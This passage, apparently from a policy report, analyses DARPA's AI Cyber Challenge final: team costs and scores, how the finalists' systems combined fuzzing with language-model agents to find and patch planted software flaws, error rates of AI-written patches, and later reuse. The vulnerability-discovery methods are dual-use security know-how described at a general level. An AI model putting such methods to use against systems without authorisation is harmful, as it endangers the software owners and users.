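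The slides list total spending in the final as $359,000, including $82,000 for models and the rest for cloud computing. At $152 per success, that would mean about 2,360 successes. However, the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues publish imply only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, or roughly $830 each. DARPA probably counted duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, which could account for half of the 2,360.

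The cost of a patch is more useful to a government with software to repair, and the teams' own spending gives a rough idea of it:

| Team | Spending in the final | Correct patches | Spending per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 31 | about $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 19 | about $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 20 | about $1,600 |

These amounts cover both search and repair, including searches that found nothing, and are still low compared with the cost of a security engineer's time. The model costs include no discount, because the rules required each team's budget to be charged at the vendors' public prices.

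These figures exclude the cost of building the systems. After the semifinal, the seven finalists together received $14 million to develop their systems for another year, which is about 39 times what they spent in the final. DARPA also gave each team $100,000 of cloud computing for development, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 of model credits. The figures also exclude the organizers' work in preparing the programs and checking the results, and the time maintainers spend reviewing patches. A government that downloads a finished system avoids most of the development cost but still has to pay people to adapt and run it.

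The spending records also show that the teams relied heavily on outside vendors' models, with about 70 percent of their model spending going to Anthropic and another 25 percent to OpenAI. At Trail of Bits, Anthropic's share was nearly 98 percent. The rules allowed custom models, but only one team used an open-weight model that it had trained further. After the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, a repeat of the contest in 2026 might have had to do without the finalists' main supplier, though most of the systems could send requests to several vendors.

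### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 percent more than Trail of Bits. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. The points below include the accuracy penalty:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
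| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because its submissions were more accurate. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220, but only 44 percent of Theori's submissions were correct. Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, winning $1.5 million less than it would have for second place.

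Most of the other gaps came from systems that broke down. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases of the round, while Trail of Bits gained little after the third phase and Theori little after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Wireshark, which the organizers released in the third phase, caused the breakdowns. Building its 47 fuzz targets, at about 21 gigabytes each, took roughly a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. Theori's system may also have failed to clean up after earlier tasks.

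Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug came second in proofs but lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly. Even the winning team's system failed on every Apache POI challenge without raising an alert. The team's leader, Taesoo Kim, said on DARPA's podcast that the team had found a serious bug in its system six hours before the deadline.

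These explanations are partly guesswork, because the teams uploaded only selected logs. Many of the study's authors belonged to Team Atlanta, but they worked with the organizers and members of two other teams, and they report their own team's failures. Further experiments in the study support the emphasis on reliability. The researchers tested an ordinary fuzzer and simple patching agents separately on the planted flaws, and concluded that a system applying such techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. Carney also warned that the scores did not measure the systems' capabilities.

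Teams that spent more on models mostly ranked higher, but this is weak evidence that better access to models earns points, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring. 42-b3yond-6ug spent about $1,100 on models and came second in proofs with a system that relied mainly on conventional fuzzing. That is one of the contest's more encouraging results for a government without access to the best models.

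Uptime also mattered in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each program's score was availability × security × evaluation × 100, according to fuzyll's *the only winning move*, so a defense that took its program offline could lose everything it had gained.

### What planted flaws can show about a state's own systems

Planting flaws lets the organizers measure what a system misses. An agency that searches its own code and finds 20 flaws cannot tell whether 5 or 500 remain. In the final, the organizers knew of 63 flaws, so they could tell that the seven systems together had missed nine. Old vulnerabilities inspired most of the planted flaws, but the organizers wrote new ones by hand so that a model could not reproduce the answer from its training data, which might have covered the originals.

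The result still depends on how hard the planted flaws were. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer called the flaws planted in curl "rather straight forward", though with only partial information and without looking closely at other programs. One was a crude memory error in code the organizers had added to support an invented protocol, "totallyfineprotocl". Another copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking its length, much as OpenSSL had failed to check a length field in Heartbleed. Two of the curl flaws were missed by every finalist, because triggering them meant working through several steps of encryption or encoding. Across the contest, however, the ordinary fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so the 86 percent includes many that a defender could find without a language model.

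Nearly half of the planted flaws, 30 of 63, were in challenges that gave the systems a proposed code change. The changes with planted flaws were at most about 1,400 lines long. These challenges are a fair test for an agency that wants to check new code before accepting it. An agency with decades of old code has a harder search because it doesn't know where to look.

The organizers also supplied source code that the competing systems could build, along with ready-to-use fuzz targets. Many government systems have neither, and even for in-house software, someone has to write the fuzz targets before the competing systems can test it properly. The contest covered only C and Java, not Python, the main language of many AI projects. It also excluded flaws in how an organization configures its systems or grants access to them. A state defending an AI project would have to check for these flaws separately,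 because an attacker may steal a model's parameters through a badly set permission without crashing anything.

The finalists ran into some of these limits when they moved to other software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had to change their systems to look for real flaws and write reports people could read. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine the compiled software inside medical devices.

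## How the finalists' systems found and patched flaws

The seven systems that a government can now download differ widely in design, but each one searches for a flaw, proves it exists and then tries to repair it. The systems use language models in all three steps. A fuzzer can run on any computer, but vendors control where their commercial models run, so a state that might lose access to those models needs to know how much of the work depends on them.

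### Fuzzing with help from a language model

Fuzzing starts from *seeds*, sample inputs that the fuzzer alters slightly and repeatedly. Good seeds save a lot of work, since a fuzzer that starts with a valid PDF file doesn't have to discover the PDF format by chance. Zhang and colleagues, who read the code of all seven systems, found that five teams had collected seeds before the contest. The teams matched the seeds to fuzz targets by name, input format or how much code each seed reached.

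Six teams also used a language model to make seeds for the fuzzer. The model reads the fuzz target, works out what kind of input it expects and, in most of the systems, writes a short Python script that generates the seeds. A script is probably easier to get right than the raw input because it can calculate a length field or compress a block of data, where one wrong byte would spoil the input.

The fuzzer eventually gets stuck, often at a check that random changes almost never satisfy. Four of the systems then prompt the model with the code the fuzzer has not reached and request an input that reaches it. Theori (2025), whose RoboDuck system does this, reports that the model could commonly reach new code even when the existing seeds no longer led to any. Shellphish had its model write a grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs, and revise it as the fuzzer's coverage changed. When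 an input crashes the program, the system runs it again to confirm the crash and keeps it as a proof of vulnerability.

### Proofs written by a language model

A model can also look for a flaw in the code and write the proof itself. RoboDuck collects suspected flaws from Infer, a conventional static analysis tool, and from models that read the code one function at a time or in batches of related files. Most of these suspected flaws aren't real, and Theori puts Infer's false-positive rate at around 99.9 percent in its setup.

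RoboDuck runs a cheap check on every report of a possible flaw, then examines the most promising ones closely. In the first step, a model labels each report "likely" or "unlikely", and the system converts the probability of that label into a score between 0 and 1. This costs about a tenth of a cent per report. An AI agent then reads the surrounding code for the best-scoring 20 percent, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, the scoring costs $10 and the closer reading of 2,000 reports costs $1,000, while reading all 10,000 closely would cost $5,000. RoboDuck never looks again at reports that score in the bottom 80 percent, even those that describe real flaws.

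For each report that survives, another agent tries to write an input that triggers the flaw. It starts with a tested Python function that converts meaningful values, such as a username and a password, into the exact bytes the fuzz target reads, so the agent can work on the flaw instead of the file format. It can query one helper agent about the source code and another about what the program did during a failed attempt. RoboDuck runs this step on three models at once, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and stops the others when one succeeds. Only a real crash counts as success, which filters out invented flaws.

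Theori's description of RoboDuck as the only finalist with a complete way to produce a proof without fuzzing seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues found agents that write proofs in five of the seven systems, and Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which draws on interviews with the teams, says that the system from the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain produced about 90 percent of its proofs by direct reasoning.

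### How the two methods feed each other

All five systems with proof-writing agents pass the agents' inputs to the fuzzer, including those that fail to cause a crash. A failed input may have the right format and reach the right function but have one wrong number, and a fuzzer can try thousands of numbers quickly. Theori saw its fuzzer use such inputs to crash a program before the agent could.

Atlantis, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system also send coverage data from their fuzzers to the agent, to show which code it still has to reach. These three systems split the agent's job between two agents. One finds an input that reaches the suspect line, and the other turns that input into a crash. If the fuzzer has already found an input that reaches the line without crashing the program, the system can skip the first step.

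The two remaining teams, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug, produced their proofs by fuzzing alone and used models mainly to supply seeds and to patch the flaws the fuzzers found.

### Many methods, fixed steps or free agents

The three prize-winning systems represent three different views of what a language model is good for. Their usage figures come from *ATLANTIS*, and the descriptions of their designs from Zhang and colleagues:

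| | Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | RoboDuck (Theori) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Run many different methods side by side | Divide the work into fixed steps and use models where other tools fall short | Let AI agents lead, with fuzzing in support |
| Patching | Eight separate agents | Four agents in a fixed order | An agent that can question a helper about the code |
| Patches without a proof | No | No | Yes, after a delay |
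| Model queries in the final | 697,000 | 614,000 | 188,000 |
| Tokens read by models | 4.1 billion | 12.8 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |

Atlantis has one search module for C, one for Java and one for both languages. The C module runs three fuzzers side by side because each does well on different programs. According to the surviving logs, the module for both languages supplied 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the contest's automatic check.

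Having a variety of patching agents also protected Atlantis when some of them failed. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes Atlantis's patching system, reports that during the final one agent failed because a code-navigation tool didn't start and another hit a vendor's rate limit, but the remaining agents kept producing patches. The program that coordinated the agents had no backup. A broken file link in the systemd challenge stopped it during startup, and Atlantis lost the chance to patch three flaws.

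Trail of Bits ran Buttercup on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rather than the strongest reasoning models, because its engineers thought a mid-tier model would be enough if they divided the task well. Buttercup read three times as many tokens as Atlantis for less money. States that can get only weaker models have the most to learn from this design. However, Buttercup's second place is imperfect evidence that the design works, because system crashes heavily affected the ranking.

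Theori took the opposite approach and built its system around models. Its engineers expected the system to improve on its own as the models improved. Such a system would presumably also lose the most performance if its owner had to switch to a worse model.

### One flaw through the repair loop

The contest's copy of shadowsocks-libev, a program for encrypted proxy connections, had a planted flaw in the function that reads JSON, a common text format for settings. JSON text can contain the word "true", so when the function reads a "t", it checks that enough text is left and then compares the next three letters with "r", "u" and "e". The check requires only three characters, though the whole word has four, so if the text ends in "tru", the function reads one byte past the end. Heartbleed involved the same kind of mistake on a far larger scale.

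Atlantis's search modules found an input that triggered this error. To find the cause, an agent took the input and the Address Sanitizer report, which names the function and line where the bad read happened, and looked up the code around it. Here the mistake was on the line that crashed, which made the repair easy, but often it is somewhere else. *Prism* (2026), a paper on one of Atlantis's patching agents, reports that the agent fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest. It fixed 64 of the 71 flaws where the place to fix appeared in the crash trace, but only 13 of the 21 where it did not.

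Next the agent wrote a patch. Its main edit changed a single digit, so that the check required four characters instead of three. Atlantis then rebuilt the program and replayed the input. With only "tru" left in the text, the function found too few characters and reported an error instead of reading on. As the last automatic check, Atlantis ran the project's own tests. When a patch fails at any of these steps, the agent can use the error message to try again, and if it gives up, another agent takes over. In later tests by Kim and colleagues, the agent that Atlantis tries first fixed 91 percent of the flaws that the whole group of agents could fix.

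Fuzzers tend to find the same flaw many times through different inputs, and maintainers don't want a separate patch for each. Atlantis replays every queued proof of vulnerability against the newly patched program and drops those that no longer cause a crash. It also tests each new patch on the proofs behind its earlier patches, and replaces an earlier patch if the new one stops those crashes as well. In the final, this removed 65 of 122 proofs from the queue. The method depends on the quality of the patches, since a crude patch that disables a whole feature would make unrelated flaws look like duplicates.

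In shadowsocks-libev, the agent's patch corrected the miscount that Atlantis had proved and two similar ones in the same function, for the words "false" and "null", that Atlantis had not discovered. The organizers had counted five flaws in this function, on different lines. Several systems grouped crashes by function and treated the five as one. Three systems also patched flaws there that they had no proof of, because they recognized the repeated mistake. A maintainer would surely prefer one patch for all of them. But a program's count of "vulnerabilities fixed" depends partly on how someone chose to divide them, which is a reason for caution when an agency publishes such a count.

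### What ordinary fuzzing finds and misses

The contest results can't show how much language models added, because a system may have missed a flaw simply by crashing. The separate fuzzing test by Zhang and colleagues is a better guide. They gave the fuzzer 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each fuzz target, ran everything three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. Combining their results with those of the contest gives this picture:

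| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by fuzzing, found by a contest system | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The strong result for C without any models overstates how well fuzzing works. Of the 40 C flaws, 21 were in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, and the organizers had made most of those 21 easy to trigger on purpose, to test repair and the handling of duplicates. The researchers also ran the fuzzer only on fuzz targets that led to a planted flaw, and a real defender doesn't know which targets those are.

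Java was much harder. Java programs often expect highly structured input, these projects came with poorer seed inputs, and several of the flaws made a program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing cleanly.

Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to language models, though they inferred it without testing the systems with the models removed. The inference is a good one because Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain had added little except models to basic fuzzing, and all three found flaws that it missed.

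Of the 22 flaws that only the contest systems found, 15 were in challenges that came with a proposed code change. A model can read the change, guess what it breaks and aim an input at that spot. Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug's system also used directed fuzzing, a conventional method that steers a fuzzer toward chosen code, but in these challenges neither found a flaw that every system without directed fuzzing missed.

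Other flaws could be triggered only by input in a strict format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF file containing a form. The models could work out the format's rules from the source code and write valid files. They also did well when a program transformed its input before it reached the flaw, for instance by decompressing it or decoding a web address. If a fuzzer changes one byte of compressed data, the data usually can't be decompressed. A model can specify the decompressed data and write a script that compresses it.

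All the finalists' systems failed on seven flaws. Two were the curl flaws that could be reached only through several steps of encryption or encoding, where the models' small errors added up. Zhang and colleagues suggest using tools to check such calculations. The other five were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and caused hangs or exhausted the memory. Because hangs look alike, the systems mistook distinct flaws for duplicates. An easily triggered hang also kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the deeper ones. No team tried temporarily patching that hang so that fuzzing could continue. A government's engineers could close this gap in the harness without a better model.

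The contest systems also missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing can find, often for mundane reasons. One systemd flaw crashes the program only on the second run. The organizers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems ran theirs once, got no crash and threw away a valid proof. An integer overflow in dav1d, a video decoder, doesn't show up under AddressSanitizer. Several teams' systems included a checking tool that can detect it, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

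### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

The same researchers tested patching with two baseline agents. MultiRetrieval is one of Atlantis's eight agents, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working proof and a crash report for every flaw. Each could make several attempts. Two experts then reviewed every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

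MultiRetrieval produced 57 such patches, of which 26 (46 percent) were wrong. Claude Code produced 53, of which 20 (38 percent) were wrong. Georgia Tech (2026), a news item about the study, applies this 38 to 46 percent range to AI-generated patches in general, but the range comes from only these two agents. The more accurate contest systems had lower error rates, about 16 percent for Atlantis and 21 percent for Buttercup. The comparison somewhat favors the contest systems, because they submitted patches only for flaws they had found and could hold back doubtful patches, while the baseline agents were given all 63 flaws.

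The accurate systems all did extra checking, such as testing a patch against several proofs of the same flaw, fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes, or having a model criticize the patch. Shellphish's system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. RoboDuck got 68 percent of its patches wrong, and the system from All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain got 77 percent wrong, mainly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

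Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the patching test with newer models and sorted 145 wrong patches by kind of error. Some patches had more than one:

| Kind of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what the program normally does | 55 | A sound check for a missing value also leaves the function early and skips later steps |
| Treats the symptom | 38 | The patch enlarges a block of memory and leaves the miscalculated size alone |
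| Adds a check that is too weak | 28 | A new limit on memory requests still allows enormous ones |
| Relies on the wrong function or type | 15 | A Wireshark patch trusts a length that the attacker supplies |
| Chooses the wrong kind of protection | 15 | A Log4j patch permits some remote lookups when it should disable them all |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch is reasonable but imperfect |

The faulty Wireshark patch repeated the Heartbleed mistake. The most common error in patches, changing the program's normal behavior, is hard to catch because the program still seems to work. In libavif, an image library, one patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. A baseline agent also mishandled the simple flaw in shadowsocks-libev. Its patch for one of the five errors there added an instruction that cut off part of the function's normal code.

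A project's tests can catch such changes only if somebody has written a test for the affected behavior. The clearest evidence is Kim and colleagues' review of Atlantis's 42 patches from the final. Of the 28 patches for planted flaws, 27 were correct. The other 14 were for flaws the organizers had not meant to include, and only 4 of those were correct. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to missing tests, since the organizers had prepared tests only for the flaws they planted. In one case, Atlantis caught the error at the top of the program and returned an empty result, leaving the faulty code unchanged. Fourteen patches are a small sample, and one of the four correct ones, for an endless loop in PDFBox, matched the maintainers' fix except for a blank line. Still, an agency with old, thinly tested code should expect results closer to 4 in 14 than to 27 in 28.

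Better models have helped. In Team Atlanta's test of models available in February 2026, the best of ten agent-model combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code with the older model. About 20 percent of the best combination's passing patches were still wrong, as were about 40 percent of the worst one's. When a model chose among passing patches from several agents, it usually did at least as well as the best single agent, and about three agents were enough. Models released since then may well do better.

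The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of agent software in this test, whereas the harness mattered more in the British pilot. The two results can be reconciled because all ten combinations used general coding tools with default settings, and these tools differ from one another much less than using a purpose-built harness differs from having no harness. Each combination ran only once, so small gaps between them mean little.

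In the 2025 test, the two agents together used $341 worth of model time, and experts then spent two person-weeks reviewing the patches.

### Dependence on two vendors

Anthropic and OpenAI received about 94 percent of the finalists' model spending. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports 1.9 million model queries in the final, or roughly 13,000 an hour. According to *ATLANTIS*, Anthropic's standard limits on how much text a customer can send per minute were too low for the contest, and the organizers negotiated a more than fourfold increase. A government agency with an ordinary account might not have been able to run its system at full speed.

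Two teams trained open-weight models for the contest, but only Team Atlanta deployed one, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models. The team's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes 20 attempts in the semifinal to patch a flaw in Nginx with a commercial model that had not seen two important definitions elsewhere in the code. Only 5 of those patches compiled. With the definitions included, 18 of 20 compiled. The team therefore trained the small model to read a crash report and decide, over four rounds, which pieces of code to fetch.

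Training used eight high-end graphics processors and seven sample flaws, and the reward depended partly on whether the final patch worked. In a test on 18 flaws, three successive versions of the model led to sound patches for 9, 11 and 10 of them. Training on new flaws tended to erase some of what the model had learned from earlier ones. In the final, the model helped to patch a memory error in Wireshark. Its role was to gather code and pass it to a commercial model, which wrote the patch, so this part of Atlantis could not have produced patches if the vendors had cut off access.

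Zhang and colleagues explain the lack of open-weight models by the teams' incentives. Training a model is costly and uncertain, and good examples of flaws and repairs are hard to collect. Writing instructions for a commercial model was cheaper and more predictable. The contest added to these incentives, since the vendors gave every team free credits for development and spending did not affect the score. Because few teams had a reason to try open-weight models, the final provides very little evidence of how well they would have done. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a future contest have a separate track for them.

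A state that lost its language model vendors could still use fuzzing and the tools for rebuilding programs, replaying proofs of vulnerability and removing duplicates. Fuzzing would still find many flaws in C programs but few in Java. The state would also lose much of its ability to examine proposed code changes, where models found most of what fuzzing missed. Repair would suffer the most, because all seven systems used language models to write their patches. Without a model, that work would return to human engineers, who are already the bottleneck.

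Such a state could get much of this back without the best model available. The baseline agents correctly patched about half of the planted flaws using a model from early 2025, so an open-weight model of similar ability should do about as well with the same software around it. Most of the systems can already use several vendors' models, so switching would be simple, though engineers would have to adjust instructions written for Claude or GPT.

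Buttercup used 12.8 billion tokens over the 143 hours of the final, an average of about 25,000 tokens a second. A government hosting the replacement on its own machines would need enough hardware to run Buttercup at that pace, or it would have to accept a slower search. A slower search may be acceptable for a ministry working through its old code over a year, but less so in the days after somebody publishes a flaw, when attackers are searching too.

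## Using the contest systems after the finals

A state that expects to lose access to a vendor's model can still keep a harness, because all seven finalists' systems are free to download and nobody can withdraw the copies. But when Chin and colleagues examined the seven code bases in March 2026, more than half a year after the teams released them, they found the systems still largely unusable by anyone except the teams that built them.

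### Three barriers to running the released code

Every team wrote its system for the Microsoft cloud environment that the organizers provided, which shut down after the final. Atlantis needs more than 20 cloud machines and 42 TiB of storage, and it calls Microsoft's cloud to add or remove machines as it runs. An agency could rebuild the setup on similar rented machines, but that would not help on an air-gapped network. Four teams have since published local versions of their systems or instructions for running them locally. For example, Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop, as one of its engineers explained on DARPA's podcast.

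The teams also duplicated one another's infrastructure. Each wrote its own software to track model spending, choose a model for each request and rebuild programs to test patches. Five of the seven built their own accounting on top of the same open-source gateway for model requests, LiteLLM. An agency that adopted two of the systems would have to maintain two sets of this software and update both regularly, because model vendors and cloud companies keep changing their interfaces. Most of the original teams seem to have stopped maintaining theirs. In slides for a 2026 conference, Chin and colleagues list two of the seven code bases as archived, three as inactive and two as active.

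The last barrier is that parts of different systems are hard to combine. If Atlantis has the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patcher, an agency can't use the two together without rewriting one of them to work inside the other system. It also can't easily tell which parts are worth keeping, because the contest scored only whole systems.

### How OSS-CRS removes the barriers

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs other people's cyber reasoning systems on ordinary machines. It joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2026, as Diecks announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (2026).

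The operator writes one configuration file and runs three commands. The first, *prepare*, packages a system's tools in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. These containers include nothing specific to the software under test, so an agency can reuse them for every search. The second command, *build-target*, compiles the software under test with additions such as Address Sanitizer. The third, *run*, starts the search, which continues until it reaches a time limit or the operator stops it.

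Several systems can search the same program at once. Each puts its seeds, proofs and patches into a shared folder where the others can pick them up, so one team's fuzzer can supply crashes to another team's patching agent. If one system fails, the others keep running. The researchers confirmed that this exchange works, but they have not yet measured whether several systems together find more than one alone.

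The configuration file also limits each system's processor cores, memory and spending on models. All model requests go through one gateway, again based on LiteLLM. The gateway gives each system its own key, adds up the cost of its requests and rejects any that would exceed its budget.

The same gateway lets an operator substitute a locally hosted model. A system requests a model by a label, such as "claude-sonnet", and the configuration file maps that label to a model. An agency can switch from Anthropic's service to an open-weight model on its own server without changing the system's code.

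However, Chin and colleagues report no test with a locally hosted model. The gateway can send requests to a local model, but it can't make the answers as good as a commercial model's. Team Atlanta wrote its prompts for commercial models, and one of Atlantis's search modules requires models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An operator could map all of those model names to one local model, but Atlantis would lose any benefit of using different models for different jobs.

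An agency could measure that loss itself. CRSBench, a companion to OSS-CRS, tests systems on problems from the contest and from Team Atlanta's own collection. The agency could run the same system with a commercial model and with a local one, and compare the results. On an air-gapped network, it would probably have to build the containers on a connected machine and then transfer them, because building them normally requires downloading other software.

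### The trial of the ported Atlantis

Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis's three search modules to OSS-CRS and tried them on real software. The trial was far smaller than the final:

| | Atlantis in the final | Atlantis on OSS-CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | More than 20 in the cloud | One, with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory |
| Programs | 53 challenge projects | 8 open-source projects |
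| Time | About 143 hours in total | Up to 24 hours per project |
| Model spending | $29,400 in total | At most $50 per search |
| Symbolic execution | Yes | No |

Dropping symbolic execution probably made little difference, since it had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results in the contest. Each search used half the machine. The eight projects included databases, network servers and cryptographic libraries, and ranged from 3,000 to almost 2 million lines of code. Some had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, while others had gone through years of fuzzing.

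The ported Atlantis, using Claude models and GPT-4o, found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. Most were memory errors in C programs, but some were logic or number-conversion errors. By the time the researchers wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed a fourth and not responded about the other six. The researchers reviewed every patch themselves before sending it.

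If each project was searched once, the models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug. That excludes the machine, reviewing the patches and porting Atlantis. Members of the group that built Atlantis did the porting in a little over eight person-days, so a ministry's engineers would probably need longer.

Later counts differ. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report seven bugs in six projects, one of them of high severity, in the summary of an August talk. These figures may be lower because maintainers rejected some of the original reports. By August the researchers had also ported components from all seven finalists' systems. Diecks gives a total of 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, which seems to cover all of Team Atlanta's work with OSS-CRS up to the spring. Even the lowest count shows that the winning system's search methods can find new bugs on a single machine that many agencies could afford.

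Although Atlantis ran locally, the code did not stay local. The researchers write in their ethics statement that they sent no data to external services, but Claude and GPT-4o are available only as external services, so the gateway must have sent them parts of the programs. This is harmless for open-source software but not for an agency's closed-source code.

OSS-CRS also accepts only software in the OSS-Fuzz format, which requires a container to build the software in, a standard build script and at least one fuzz target. More than 1,000 open-source projects already meet these requirements, but an agency's own payment or records software probably doesn't.

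### Whether a general coding agent is enough

General models have improved since the final, so an agency might consider using an ordinary coding agent instead of the contest systems. Team Atlanta's 2026 test supports that choice for patching. Even the weakest combination of agent and model correctly patched about 36 of the 63 planted flaws. Atlantis produced 27 correct patches for planted flaws in the final, though it had to find the flaws first.

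Specialized patching agents therefore look hard to justify now. Team Atlanta's choices support this, since the first repair component its members added to OSS-CRS used Claude Code, and they later added versions of all the agents from the test.

An agency still needs the rest of the test setup to get similar results. Every agent in the test received a program that was ready to build, an input that crashed it and a crash report. The test software checked each patch automatically and returned any error message to the agent, which had up to three attempts. The agency also needs reviewers to catch wrong patches that pass the automatic checks. Team Atlanta found these by reading all 630 patches by hand.

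GitHub's Copilot, which can run models from several vendors, often did better with a model than the vendor's own agent did. It beat OpenAI's agent when running GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's when running Claude Opus 4.6. The differences were only a few patches, but a harness apparently doesn't have to come from the company that made the model, which is encouraging for a state that may have to change models. The test included only commercial models, so it gives no figure for open-weight ones.

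Patching tests don't show whether the contest systems still help with discovery, and Mythos Preview and the British pilot both found serious flaws without them. The contestants mainly argue that their systems cost less. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude tokens without realizing it and end up with unimportant bugs. Brunson's company has its own tool to promote, and the contest systems also run on tokens bought from the same vendors. Those systems can save money by using fuzzers and other conventional tools for part of the work and by capping spending on models, though an agency can also cap spending on a commercial agent.

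### Who has used the systems

When the contest ended, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that applied their systems to real infrastructure software, including hospital systems, according to ARPA-H. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. By the time this program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the databases SQLite and Redis, and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability. That is several times what the finalists spent on computing for each patch in the contest, but the prizes also had to reward checking reports and dealing with maintainers. The teams left $570,000 unclaimed, so a shortage of prize money did not limit them.

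Some teams have kept using their systems since the finals. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, the system from the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that maintainers have patched 36 of them. That is more than half, compared with about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. The comparison is rough because Anthropic sent about 80 times as many reports, many of them recent, but maintainers probably find a small number of reports easier to handle.

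How a team approaches maintainers also matters. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks says some projects thought it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself by submitting an AI-written code change. The teams' working group suggested first opening an issue that explains how the system found the flaw, with the patch attached for consideration. The maintainers of CUPS, a widely used printing system, welcomed the FuzzingBrain team's work, which included new fuzz targets as well as patches.

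In most of this work, the teams ran the systems themselves and searched open-source code. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take part, even though DARPA has briefed several industry councils and introduced the teams to operators. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organizations by spring 2026. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work in their environments, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. The biggest success was Trail of Bits' work on medical devices with the US health department, which the company says has fixed many vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits used its new system for compiled software for that work, not Buttercup.

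None of these accounts from DARPA, ARPA-H, OpenSSF and the teams names an agency, hospital or utility that runs one of the seven systems on its own machines. Some may do so, since anyone can download the code without telling the teams. But the agencies that have publicly adopted AI for this work have turned to vendors. CISA has searched government code with Mythos, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*. Nextgov's *Cyber Defense* reports that select agencies can also preview MDASH, a Microsoft tool for finding flaws, in the company's government cloud. A vendor can offer a working service with support, while an agency that downloads an inactive code base has to maintain it.

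DARPA has also turned to a commercial product that came out of the contest, Theori's Xint. In September 2026 it selected Xint.io to look for vulnerabilities in the source code of messaging applications used in military communications, according to the Business Wire press release *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026). The US government, which helped pay for Theori's open-source system through prizes, now appears to be buying work done with the company's commercial system.

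ARPA-H has committed up to $43 million to ten teams in UPGRADE, its medical device security program. That is about 30 times the amount offered for integration after the contest. Carney manages the program, and Trail of Bits and Georgia Tech lead two of the teams, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. The aim is for hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months.

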